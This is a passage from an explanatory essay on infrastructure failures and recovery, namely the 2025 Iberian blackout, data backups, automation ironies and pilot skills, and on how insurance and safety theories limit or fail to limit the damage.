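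Voltage depends on reactive power, energy that flows back and forth between the grid and the electric and magnetic fields around its equipment without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and equipment that produces it raises the voltage. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains that a power line tends to raise the voltage when it carries little current. Reactive power is hard to send over long distances, so each region needs its own equipment to absorb it.

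In the half hour before the collapse, the grid went through two periods of oscillation, in which power and voltage swung up and down. One came from the electronic controls of a plant in southern Spain, and the other was a familiar pattern in which generators at opposite ends of Europe swing against each other. Operators took the standard measures of cutting exports to France and reconnecting ten lines, and the oscillations stopped. But the lines now carried less current, so the voltage rose.

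The operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had been low during the oscillations. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in use. The rest was available, but a person had to decide to connect it and then do so.

From 12:32 the voltage climbed quickly. At 12:32:57 a protection system disconnected a transformer near Granada, cutting off 355 MW of generation. Plants producing 727 MW near Badajoz disconnected at 12:33:16, and another 928 MW of generation was lost about a second later. Each plant had been absorbing reactive power, so every disconnection raised the voltage further and made the next one more likely. At 12:33:19 the Iberian grid began to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe. It collapsed at 12:33:24, 27 seconds after the Granada transformer disconnected.

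The three large trips added up to about 2,000 MW, within the 3,000 MW that Europe's primary reserves are meant to cover, although smaller losses beforehand had used up some of that margin. The grid was short of local voltage control. Spain's solar and wind farms absorbed reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, and some conventional power stations faced no financial penalty for failing to provide the voltage support that the rules required. Only ten conventional stations were providing voltage support at the time, according to Bialek, and another that operators had asked to start did not connect in time. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the panel's simulations showed that larger margins of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

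Load shedding worked as designed but could not save the grid. It disconnected customers because the frequency was falling, but their equipment had been absorbing reactive power, so disconnecting them raised the voltage further. Investigators concluded that the grid would have collapsed even if the load shedding had been blocked. Its designers had prepared for a shortage of generation, and the cascade was well under way by the time the frequency fell far enough to trigger it.

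Red Eléctrica (2025), Spain's grid operator, argued that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". They did in the sense that the criterion covers the loss of one element and many plants disconnected. But the plants did not fail independently, because the voltage rise from each loss helped to cause the next. Red Eléctrica also acknowledged that it had assumed in its daily calculations that every power plant would follow the rules. Some did not, and others disconnected while the voltage was still within the legal limit. A grid can pass the N-1 test in the operator's calculations and fail it in practice if the plants behave differently from the model.

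Red Eléctrica had an interest in blaming the generators. In April 2026 the Spanish competition and energy regulator opened investigations into both Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and the results were not yet known in August. The panel did not assign legal responsibility, but the causes it listed include some that only the generators could have fixed and others, such as the manual reactors, that were part of the grid.

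Portugal had better voltage controls than Spain because its solar and wind farms helped to regulate voltage. No Portuguese plant disconnected until Spain's voltage surged, but Portugal still lost power. France kept its power, except in a small area near the border, because automatic devices cut the lines to Spain at 12:33:21. Connected grids can share reserves, but failures can also spread between them unless the connections can be cut within seconds.

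### Restarting from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start. A gas or coal plant has pumps, fans and control systems that normally draw power from the grid. After a total blackout, operators begin with plants that can start without the grid, a process called a black start. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, told Euronews (2025) that hydropower was used for this in the Iberian blackout. Hydroelectric stations are suitable because they need little more than water behind the dam and a battery or small generator to open the gates.

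The first station energises a nearby line, and operators connect a small group of customers to it. They add customers in small steps because supply and demand must balance, and a single station is easily unbalanced. In Portugal the first steps were about 5 MW each, according to INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout*. BBC News' *How Spain powered back to life from unprecedented national blackout* reports that turning everything on at once risked overloading the system and causing another massive outage. The station and its customers form an electrical island, which operators use to start other power stations. They enlarge the island and join it to its neighbours once their frequencies and voltages match.

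Borrowing power from a neighbour that is still running is quicker than a black start, in which power stations restart without outside supply. Spain used both methods. ENTSO-E's preliminary timeline (2025) records that the first line from France was live at 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and that the connection to Morocco followed at 13:04. Several Spanish hydroelectric stations had begun their black starts by about 13:30.

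Attempts to start islands failed in Galicia, Cantabria, Andalusia and other areas, according to Power Magazine, and these areas had to wait for power from neighbouring regions. Portugal had two black-start plants, and both failed at first. One started at 16:11 and the other at 17:26, about five hours after the blackout. Power reached Portugal over a line from Spain at 18:36, which sped up the restoration. Portugal's transmission grid was back at 00:22 and Spain's at around 04:00. By 07:00, power was back for 99.95% of Spanish demand, according to Red Eléctrica.

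The recovery was fast, but it depended heavily on help from abroad. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* notes that the rest of Europe disconnected promptly and safely. This allowed France to supply power eleven minutes later. In a continent-wide blackout, operators would have only their black-start plants, and those performed unevenly.

The panel found other weaknesses that nobody would notice on a normal day. The grid operators' voice links kept working, but those of some local distribution companies and power stations failed, so staff had trouble coordinating. Small solar installations, which operators could not see or control, destabilised some of the islands. The panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, and voice links that work for at least 24 hours without the public telephone network. It also recommended automatic control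 of the reactors.

### How long, and how much is lost

An electricity grid has recovered when the power is back on, but a computer system also has to recover its data, so engineers use two measures. Recovery time is how long the service is unavailable. Recovery point is the moment to which technicians can restore the data, and anything entered between then and the failure is lost. Organisations usually set a target for each, but the targets are of little use until someone has checked them by actually restoring a system.

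Suppose a hospital department backs up its records at 2 a.m. every night. The server fails at 3 p.m., and technicians restore the records by 9 p.m. The recovery time is six hours, and the department loses 13 hours of data. If staff make 40 entries an hour, 520 entries are lost, and staff have written another 240 on paper during the outage. With hourly backups, the department would lose at most about 40 entries, but it would still be without its system for six hours. A standby server could cut the recovery time to minutes.

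A standby server that copies every change immediately works well if the main server fails. But if a person, a bug or an AI agent deletes the records, the standby deletes them too, so recovery also requires older copies that nobody can overwrite.

On 31 January 2017, an engineer at GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, accidentally deleted most of the main database while trying to repair its link to a standby database. There were no routine backups, because the backup program did not match the database version and had been failing for some time. The mail system had rejected the program's e-mail warnings. By luck, an engineer had made a copy for testing about six hours earlier. The company lost six hours of changes and took about 18 hours to restore the service, largely because the disks holding the copy were slow.

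A backup program can usually confirm only that it has written a file. To restore a service, technicians also need the file to be complete, compatible software, the decryption key, a working login and instructions stored away from the damaged servers. At Guy's and St Thomas', the instructions were on one of those servers. Hospitals add new systems every year, and staff may forget to back up the latest one. Technicians may also need to restore the login system before they can sign in to restore the rest.

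Even a perfect backup may take too long to restore. Moving 40 terabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 89 hours. A manager who has promised recovery within eight hours could calculate this in advance, but the other faults usually appear only when someone tries to rebuild the service from the backup, preferably on separate machines and without help from the person who set it up. Similarly, Portugal's two black-start plants had contracts to start without the grid, but both failed at the first attempt.

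### Bainbridge's ironies

When a machine fails, the fallback is often for a person to take over. In her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes this person less able to take over. Her examples came mostly from industrial plants and aircraft.

She argued that designers automate because they consider people unreliable, but can automate only the tasks they understand well enough to specify. That leaves operators with the rest, which are likely to be the difficult ones. They also have to watch the automatic system and take control if it goes wrong.

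People are poorly suited to monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Designers also often install a computer because it decides faster than a person or takes more into account. The operator then cannot check its decisions as it makes them, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

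Taking over is harder still. Manual skills fade without use, so an operator who was once an expert may have become a beginner after years of monitoring. People also recall knowledge more easily if they use it often. An operator who steps in suddenly has to work out the current state of the process during the emergency, which someone already controlling it by hand would know. Bainbridge noted that operators at some plants used to arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing.

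The first generation to supervise an automatic system may cope well when it fails, because its members learned the work by doing it by hand. Bainbridge warned that later generations would not have those skills. A hospital that moved from paper to computers last year has a similar advantage, which it will lose as the staff who worked on paper leave.

She proposed that operators of automated systems take manual control for a short time on every shift or, where this is impossible, practise on simulators. But a simulator can only reproduce faults that somebody has thought of. Her final irony is that the most reliable automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely have to act.

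### Can airline pilots still fly by hand?

Airline pilots are a good test of this argument, since the autopilot flies most of a typical flight and researchers can switch it off in a simulator and measure what happens.

Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected airline pilots to fly an approach to a runway by hand, using only basic instruments. They were captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The long-haul pilots, who get less practice because they make far fewer landings, strayed further from the correct path. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did. The two fleets differ in other ways, such as the aircraft they fly, so practice may not explain the whole gap.

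Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) were more reassuring about hand control in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. They tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with varying levels of automation. The pilots could mostly still control the aircraft and scan the instruments, even if they rarely practised. They had much more trouble with the thinking that automation normally does for them: keeping track of their position without a moving map, deciding what to do next, and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was on tended to do worse at these tasks.

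The two results are compatible, since both studies roughly suggest that pilots can fly by hand less precisely than before and still fly safely. The loss of judgement is more worrying, because an emergency is likely to begin with working out what has gone wrong, which the pilots found hard.

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The speed readings were wrong for less than a minute, but one pilot pulled the nose up until the wings lost their lift, and the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had never been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude.

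Such accidents are rare, and flying became much safer during the decades when airlines automated it. The evidence therefore supports Bainbridge's case for practice but does not support removing autopilots.

### What made the difference

Time matters most, because it decides whether a person can be the fallback. Even a well-trained operator could not have diagnosed the Spanish voltage surge and connected the reactors by hand in the 27 seconds after the Granada transformer tripped, so the panel was right to ask for automatic controls. The Air France crew had a few minutes, which would have been enough if they had practised that situation. Staff on a ward usually have time to find the forms, and even inexperienced staff can ask a colleague how to fill them in.

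If there is enough time, services next need backup equipment that does not depend on the failed system. Paper worked during the CrowdStrike outage because it did not depend on the Windows computers that had crashed. The power lines from France worked because France had disconnected from the failing grid. Some telephones in Spain and Portugal went dead because they depended on the power supply that their users were trying to restore. Practice cannot make up for a tool that fails along with the system, but a realistic drill is a good way to identify such a tool.

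Practice seems to matter more for recovery than for simple fallback. Hospital staff who had never followed the official procedure often managed with improvised workarounds, though with some errors and extra effort. Improvising is much harder when restarting a grid, where one wrong step can collapse an island (a section running on its own) and force operators to start over, or when restoring a database whose backup is missing.

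Staffing limits how long a service can run on fallback procedures. These take more labour than normal work and often need the same people as the recovery. During a hospital outage, a nurse who writes orders by hand may also have to enter them into the system afterwards, while looking after new patients. Plans that cover only forms and generators omit this limit. A hospital that can manage on paper for a day may not have enough rested staff to continue much longer, even if it still has supplies.

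## How does insurance limit the damage from failures, and when can it not?

An institution that gets through an outage still has to pay for it, and the costs can be large enough to put a firm out of business. Insurers spread these costs over many policyholders and many years. This works well when failures affect a few policyholders at a time, but badly when they affect a large share at once.

### Pooling

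Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in any year. Each firm loses an average of $10,000 a year, but an uninsured firm that has a loss must bear the full $1 million. Together the firms can expect about 100 losses a year, and if the losses are independent, the number will usually be between 80 and 120. An insurer can therefore charge each firm a little over $10,000 a year and be fairly sure it can pay every claim.

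How sure depends on the number of policyholders, $n$, and on how closely their losses are linked. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of one policyholder's loss, a measure of how far it typically falls from its average. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two policyholders' losses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always move together. The total has $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, so the variance of the average loss is

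$$\frac{n\sigma^2 + n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}$$

and its standard deviation is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n} + \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\rho}$$

For 10,000 policyholders, this is $0.01\sigma$ when $\rho = 0$ and about $0.22\sigma$, or 22 times as much, when $\rho = 0.05$. Adding more policyholders hardly helps in the second case, because the result never falls below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$. With a million policyholders it would still be about $0.22\sigma$. Shared causes limit the value of extra policyholders much as they limit the value of extra generators.

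Even a correlation of 0.05 between firms' losses can be dangerous for an insurer. Suppose that 0.5% of the firms have a loss in nineteen years out of twenty, and 10.5% do in the twentieth. The average is still 1%, and the correlation is just under 0.05. The insurer now pays 50 claims in most years and 1,050 in the bad one, when it pays out $950 million more than it collected for expected losses. It could save $50 million in each good year, but the bad year may come before it has saved enough.

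If the losses were independent, about $30 million of spare capital would cover a year three standard deviations worse than average. With correlated losses, which tend to hit many insured parties at once, the insurer needs about thirty times as much. If investors want a 10% annual return on that capital, the correlation raises the premium before expenses from $10,300 to $19,500. Many firms would refuse to pay nearly twice their average loss.

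Insurers can reduce the problem by buying their own insurance, called reinsurance. A reinsurer that covers both hurricanes in Florida and earthquakes in Japan can hold less capital than local insurers would need in total, because large losses in the two places are nearly independent. Spreading risk across regions helps much less with a faulty software update that reaches both places at once.

### Moral hazard and the terms of a policy

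Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will bear the loss. Suppose one of the firms could cut its risk from 1% to 0.5% by spending $3,000 a year on maintenance. The maintenance would prevent an average of $5,000 in losses a year, so an uninsured firm should pay for it. A fully insured firm would spend $3,000 and save nothing, unless the insurer noticed and lowered the premium.

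A deductible is the part of each loss that the policyholder pays before the insurer pays anything. With a $100,000 deductible, the maintenance saves the firm an average of only $500 a year. The maintenance would be worthwhile only if the deductible exceeded $600,000, which would leave the firm with little insurance. Deductibles discourage small claims, but an insurer that wants the maintenance done usually has to offer a discount for it and check that it was done.

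A limit is the most an insurer will pay. It protects the insurer's solvency and leaves the policyholder with a reason to avoid very large losses. But a firm cannot lose more than it owns. If a firm with $50 million in assets causes $1 billion of harm, its victims will go without most of their compensation. Economists call such a firm "judgment-proof". *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), a survey by an employee of a company that insures AI, argues that compulsory insurance can make such a firm more careful. The firm has to pay a premium every year, instead of facing only a distant loss that it would never have paid in full. If the premium depends on the firm's precautions, the firm has a reason to take them.

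Insurers can exclude whole causes of loss from a policy, such as war, and some have begun to exclude AI. Exclusions are the simplest way for an insurer to protect its capital from correlated losses. The policyholder bears any excluded loss, and may discover this only after making a claim.

### Boilers and electrical equipment

Insurers pay for accidents, so they have a reason to prevent them. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that in some areas insurers could do this better than government, because they already collect the necessary information.

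Boiler insurance is an early example of combining insurance with inspection. In the United States during the 1850s, a boiler exploded almost every four days, according to Munich Re, which now owns the country's oldest boiler insurer. After a disastrous explosion in England in 1854, boiler users in Manchester founded an association that inspected boilers but did not insure them. An English company began doing both in 1859, and the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company brought the idea to America in 1866.

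Boiler insurers spent about half of their premium income on inspection, Fitch reported in *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* (c. 1916). In ten years, inspectors found nearly 1.7 million defects, slightly more than a tenth of them dangerous. Without inspection, some of the boilers with dangerous defects would probably have exploded. Fitch, who worked in the industry, also claimed that inspection reduced insurers' losses relative to premiums and that cutting it to save money would be a mistake.

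It is hard to tell from the number of explosions how much the insurers achieved. The Hartford company's records, published in March 1881 in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*, show 170 explosions and 259 deaths in the previous year. That is more explosions than in the 1850s, but American industry also had many more boilers. Most locomotive boilers were uninsured, yet Fitch acknowledged that their explosions fell noticeably after the federal government began to control their design and inspection. Inspection seems to prevent explosions whoever employs the inspector. Federal officials were already inspecting steamboat boilers before the Hartford company existed, and the insurers' contribution was to bring regular inspection to factories.

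American fire insurers took a similar approach to electricity. In 1894 they began to pay for a small laboratory in Chicago, later called Underwriters Laboratories, to test electrical equipment. Sharing one laboratory made sense because an insurer that paid for its own research would also have helped its competitors. Building inspectors and shops came to value the laboratory's approval too, so manufacturers had a reason to seek it even if they bought no insurance. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, counts electrical standards among insurers' successes, and GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* cites the laboratory as a precedent for insuring AI agents. The number of fires the laboratory prevented is hard to estimate because wiring, building codes and firefighting were all improving at the time.

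### What anaesthetists learned from insurance claims

In the early 1980s, anaesthetists made up 3% of insured doctors in the United States but accounted for 11% of the money paid for injuries to patients, and their premiums were rising sharply. A single hospital sees too few serious anaesthetic injuries to find a pattern, but insurers had files on such injuries from all over the country. In 1984 the American Society of Anesthesiologists set up the Closed Claims Project to study these files.

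*The American Society of Anesthesiologists Closed Claims Project* (Cheney, 1999), an account by the project's director, describes the method. Practising anaesthetists visited the insurers and filled in a standard form for each finished claim. By 1999 they had collected more than 4,000 claims from 35 insurance organisations. The society paid for the work, and the insurers supplied the files.

Among the first 900 claims, the researchers found 14 in which a young, healthy patient's heart had suddenly stopped during spinal anaesthesia. Six died and the other eight had permanent brain damage, even though the doctors had treated them appropriately by the standards of the day. The researchers suggested that heart massage alone sent too little blood to the brain in such patients, and recommended giving adrenaline early. Later reports supported this advice. A single hospital would probably not have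 seen enough of these cases to connect them.

Breathing problems caused a much larger share of the deaths and brain injuries. Often the patient was getting too little air, or the doctor had put the breathing tube into the gullet instead of the windpipe. Two devices can reveal these mistakes in time: a pulse oximeter, which measures oxygen in the blood, and a capnograph, which measures carbon dioxide in the breath. The society used the project's findings when it wrote standards requiring such monitoring. At least one insurer, in Alabama, also encouraged it by taking 20% off the premium if an anaesthetist used both devices and recorded doing so, according to *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced*, a newsletter article from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation.

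The share of claims involving death or brain damage fell from 56% in the 1970s to 31% in the early 1990s. As Cheney points out, this does not prove that serious injuries became rarer, because the share would also fall if more patients claimed for minor injuries. The project could not calculate a rate because nobody knew how many anaesthetics the insured doctors had given. But premiums also fell. Claims for inadequate ventilation, which monitoring should detect, became less common, while claims for difficult intubation, which monitoring should not affect much, stayed roughly constant. We would expect this pattern if the monitors were working, but it does not prove that they were.

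The project also shows how slowly insurers learn from claims. A claim took about five years to close and reach the database. The delay was acceptable in anaesthesia because the human body and the basic technique changed little, but five-year-old lessons about software may be obsolete.

### When insurance makes people less careful

Critics object that many of insurers' safety efforts merely undo carelessness that insurance caused. The fair comparison is therefore with a world without insurance, and there the evidence is mixed. A study of American drivers that Trout cites found strong evidence of moral hazard from car insurance. In another, drivers who let their insurer monitor them in return for a possible discount became 30% safer, though they were safer than average to begin with. Insurance against small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to make firms pollute more, but insurance against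 disasters such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks seems to make them more careful.

This difference makes sense, because the cost of an inspection is often justified only when the possible claim is large. The insurer also has to be able to see the danger and connect it to a particular policyholder. Asbestos insurers could do neither in the 1950s, because the illnesses and lawsuits came decades later.

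Avraham and Porat argue in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023) that a single insurer gains in the short run if its customers have fewer accidents, but the industry as a whole would have nothing to sell without risk. They accuse insurers of trying to slow down self-driving cars for this reason. However, car insurers also lobbied for compulsory airbags, so they do not always act on the industry's long-term interest.

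### Cyber insurance and NotPetya

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking and from some computer failures. It has done less to improve safety than boiler insurance has, partly because hackers, unlike cracks in a boiler, change their methods to get around defenses. For years many insurers relied on annual questionnaires in which customers described their own security.

Some insurers have even made it harder for companies to learn from attacks. According to Trout, they sometimes provide lawyers who stop outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This reduces the company's risk of losing a lawsuit, but makes it more likely to suffer the same attack again. More recently, insurers have begun to act much more like the boiler inspectors, continuously scanning customers' systems and requiring basic protections such as a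 second proof of identity at login.

Cyber insurance has done well as a business. In 2017 American cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums in claims, despite two worldwide attacks that year, WannaCry and NotPetya. Trout takes this as a sign that insurers were pricing catastrophes fairly well. NotPetya is poor evidence for that, because some of its largest claims were made on other kinds of policies.

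NotPetya was malicious software that spread from a Ukrainian accounting program in June 2017 and wrecked computers at companies around the world. The American and British governments blamed the Russian military. The damage came to about $10 billion, of which about $3 billion was insured. The drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion under its property policies, and its insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded hostile or warlike acts. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, holding that the exclusion did not apply to this kind of attack, and the remaining parties settled in January 2024. The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

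Later customers may find it harder to win such claims than Merck did. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies starting in 2023. This is prudent for insurers, since one such attack could hit thousands of policyholders in a day, but firms may then lack cover for the attacks they would find hardest to survive.

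Much of the damage from the CrowdStrike outage was uninsured too. Insurers lost between $400 million and $1.5 billion, while the outage cost tens of billions worldwide. Cyber policies often pay for an interruption only after a waiting period of several hours, which works like a deductible measured in time. Most of the hospital disruptions that researchers timed that day ended within six hours.

### Terrorism

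When private insurers withdraw, a government may provide a backstop by promising to pay losses above what insurers can bear. Before 11 September 2001, American insurers normally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them about $60 billion in today's money, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA)* (2026). Insurers and reinsurers then cut back their terrorism cover. Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026) reports that construction projects stopped because lenders required that cover.

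Congress responded in 2002 with a law that requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and commits the government to sharing their losses. The government pays nothing unless it certifies the attack and total losses for the year exceed $200 million. Each insurer then bears losses up to 20% of its annual premiums on the relevant kinds of insurance, and the government pays 80% of the rest. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $700 million in terrorism losses would bear the first $200 million and $100 million of the remaining $500 million, and the government would pay the other $400 million.

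Taxpayers provide this money at first, but the government must recover some or all of it through a surcharge on commercial insurance. Much of the cost would therefore fall on businesses unaffected by the attack. Insurers pay nothing in advance for the backstop. Because they bear a share of the losses, they have a reason not to insure too many buildings in one district, but the backstop itself does not reward an owner who makes a building safer.

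The programme was supposed to last three years while insurers developed a private solution, but they have not developed one, and Congress has extended the programme four times. In 2026 the House and the Senate each passed a bill to extend it for another seven years. The government has never certified an attack or paid a claim, so nobody knows how well the programme would work. Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* asks whether a scheme designed for physical attacks could cope with a catastrophic cyberattack, a possibility the law hardly mentions.

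### Bank deposits

Deposit insurance is unusual because the promise to pay can prevent the loss it covers. A bank lends out most of its depositors' money, so it cannot repay them all at once. If depositors expect others to withdraw, each has a reason to withdraw first, and even a sound bank may fail. Insured depositors who know they will get their money back have no reason to join the rush.

In the United States, banks pay premiums into a fund run by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which repays insured depositors when a bank fails. The fund can borrow from the Treasury if it runs short. But insured depositors have little reason to care how a bank uses their money, so a reckless bank can attract deposits as easily as a careful one. Regulators try to compensate by examining banks, requiring them to hold capital and charging riskier banks higher premiums.

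In the 1980s this supervision failed for the savings and loans, mortgage lenders with their own insurance fund. Regulators let many insolvent lenders stay open, and some made risky investments with insured deposits because their owners had nothing left to lose. The fund ran out of money, and taxpayers eventually paid about $124 billion.

Limits on deposit insurance are supposed to give large depositors a reason to monitor their bank. But at Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, more than 90% of deposits were above the $250,000 limit or were otherwise uninsured. Customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. The government protected all the deposits and later charged other banks for the cost. That probably stopped the panic from spreading, but large depositors who expect the same treatment next time have less reason to monitor their bank.

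### Nuclear accidents

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the American nuclear power industry pays for accident damage before the taxpayer does. Before the act, utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Report 109-99*, owners accept all liability for harm to the public from an extraordinary nuclear accident and give up most of their legal defences. In return, the law caps what they owe. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* lists the current amounts.

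| Layer | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | $500 million per site | A pool of insurers, from annual premiums |
| Deferred premiums | About $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion from 95 reactors | All reactor owners, after an accident |
| Surcharge | Up to about $7.9 million more per reactor | All reactor owners, after an accident |
| Anything above this | No fixed amount | Whoever Congress decides |

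The total is a little over $16 billion, but most of it would arrive slowly. Owners pay at most $24.7 million per reactor each year, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so they would need more than six years to pay the deferred premiums in full. The act does not specify a source of money for losses above the cap.

The most serious test so far was the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Insurers were ready to pay by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave. They advanced money for living expenses without waiting for a court to decide who was at fault. They eventually paid about $71 million, well within the private layer, so the deferred premiums remain untested.

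Every owner would have to pay for another's accident, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. But this incentive was not enough by itself. Congress added the deferred premiums in 1975, but Trout notes that the owners did not set up a joint safety body until after Three Mile Island.

The private insurers inspect reactors and charge more for those they consider riskier, and their ratings roughly agree with the regulator's. In the 1970s their premiums implied about one serious accident per 400 years of running a reactor, while an official study estimated one per 20,000 years. The actual rate turned out to be closer to the insurers' figure. The premiums may have been high partly out of caution, since insurers tend to charge more for risks they know little about.

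### Does the cap subsidise danger?

Critics of Price-Anderson say that the cap lets reactor owners take risks at the public's expense. Suppose a severe accident would cause $100 billion of harm, about $84 billion more than the industry would have to pay. If a reactor has a one in 100,000 chance of such an accident each year, the cap is worth about $840,000 a year to the reactor's owner. If the chance is one in 10,000, it is worth $8.4 million. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million. The cap could therefore be worth less than the premium or several times more, depending on a probability that nobody knows well.

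Defenders reply that the act makes compensation possible. Without it, victims would have to sue a single company, perhaps prove negligence, and then collect from whatever assets it had left. Few utilities could pay $16 billion. Japan did not limit the liability of the company that owned Fukushima Daiichi, but the company could not pay the tens of billions of dollars it owed in compensation. The Japanese government had to provide the money, which that company and other nuclear operators are to repay over many years.

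Congress could remove the cap on the owner's liability and still keep both layers of insurance and the quick payments. The cap's defenders are right that unlimited liability does not create unlimited money, but that is a reason to have the shared fund, which does not need a cap. If the owner were liable for any damage above the insurance, victims would lose nothing and the owner would risk the rest of its assets. The owner already has a strong reason to avoid a meltdown, because it would lose the reactor, but that loss is the same whether the radiation stays inside the building or reaches a city.

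The remaining argument for the cap is that investors would not build reactors without it. This was plausible in 1957 and may still be true. But if investors will build only when someone else bears the worst losses, the cap is a subsidy, as the critics say. The electricity may be worth the subsidy, but that is a question of energy policy rather than insurance.

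## Why do safeguards decay, or cause accidents of their own?

Early on 28 March 1979, the pumps that fed water to the steam generators at Three Mile Island stopped. Backup pumps started automatically, but somebody had left the valves on their pipes closed. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened to let steam out, then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. When the emergency cooling came on, they cut it back because they thought the reactor contained too much water, and about half the core melted.

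The plant had many safeguards, but the operators could not tell what the safeguards were doing. Perrow built his theory of normal accidents on this case.

### Perrow and the Berkeley researchers

In the complex, tightly coupled systems that worried Perrow, a new safeguard is another part that can fail, affect other parts and confuse the operators. He therefore thought that extra safeguards could make accidents more likely, and that society should give up technologies whose accidents would be catastrophic. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes an example from 1966. Engineers had added zirconium to the Fermi reactor in Michigan as an extra safety feature, but a piece of it broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

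A group at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that seemed to avoid such accidents: an electricity grid operator, air traffic control and the US Navy's aircraft carriers. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how aircraft land on the carriers. A landing aircraft uses its hook to catch a cable attached to a braking engine, which the crew must set for the aircraft's weight. If they set it too high, the cable can pull the hook off, and if they set it too low, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck.

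Separate teams set each of the four engines by hand, and up to a dozen people listen for mistakes. By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 of these landings, which took about a million settings, with no record of a setting error that cost an aircraft. Experienced sailors thought the whole fleet had made perhaps six or seven serious errors in twenty years. The researchers put the rate at about one in a million settings.

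The Berkeley group credited the Navy's habits as much as its equipment. The most junior sailor on deck could stop flight operations, and nobody would punish him for being wrong. Almost the entire crew changed about every forty months, so the ship had to train people continually. When two weeks of one carrier's preparation were cut to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly increased. The group therefore expected added checks to make an organisation safer, as long as it kept practising them.

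### Why neither theory is easy to refute

The two sides have mostly exchanged examples. Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that Perrow's theory does not appear to be falsifiable. A plant's long safe record doesn't refute the theory, because its normal accident may still be to come. Whether an accident counts as "normal" also depends on where analysts choose to draw the system's boundaries.

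Perrow rated industries for complexity and coupling, and admitted that his knowledge of their accidents may have influenced the ratings. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) argues that the ratings predict accidents poorly. Airliners are in his most dangerous category but rarely crash, while mining is fairly low on his chart but has killed many people. However, Perrow separates accidents that start with one broken part from those that come from unexpected interactions, so a simple count of accidents cannot show whether his ratings are right.

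The Berkeley theory has a similar weakness. The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, so they could not tell whether less successful ones had the same habits. Roberts suggested calling an organisation highly reliable if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and had not. Dulac and colleagues point out that an organisation might pass this test and still have an accident every day, because a dangerous activity could go wrong at almost any second. They add that carrier landings have a higher accident rate than many other high-risk activities.

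The organisations may not have been tightly coupled either. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake, and a carrier in peacetime can usually send an aircraft round for another attempt at landing. If the organisations were not tightly coupled, Perrow would have predicted their good records.

Some parts of the Berkeley theory can be tested. Randall, Slovensky and colleagues (2021), in *The Relationship between High-reliability practice and Hospital-acquired conditions*, surveyed 25 American children's hospital organisations. Those with a better safety culture had lower rates of serious harm, but the overall score for high-reliability practices had no clear relationship with harm. This is weak support for the theory, because it is one positive result among several comparisons in a small sample.

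Leveson and colleagues think both sides wrongly assume that accidents begin with a component failing. In 1999 the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during its descent, which produced a signal that its software registered as a landing. The software shut down the engines and the spacecraft crashed. Every part had done what its designers specified, so a second copy of each would have made no difference. In their view, accidents in complex systems are not inevitable, but adding backups is often a poor way to prevent them. It is better to remove the hazard, simplify the design or loosen the coupling between parts.

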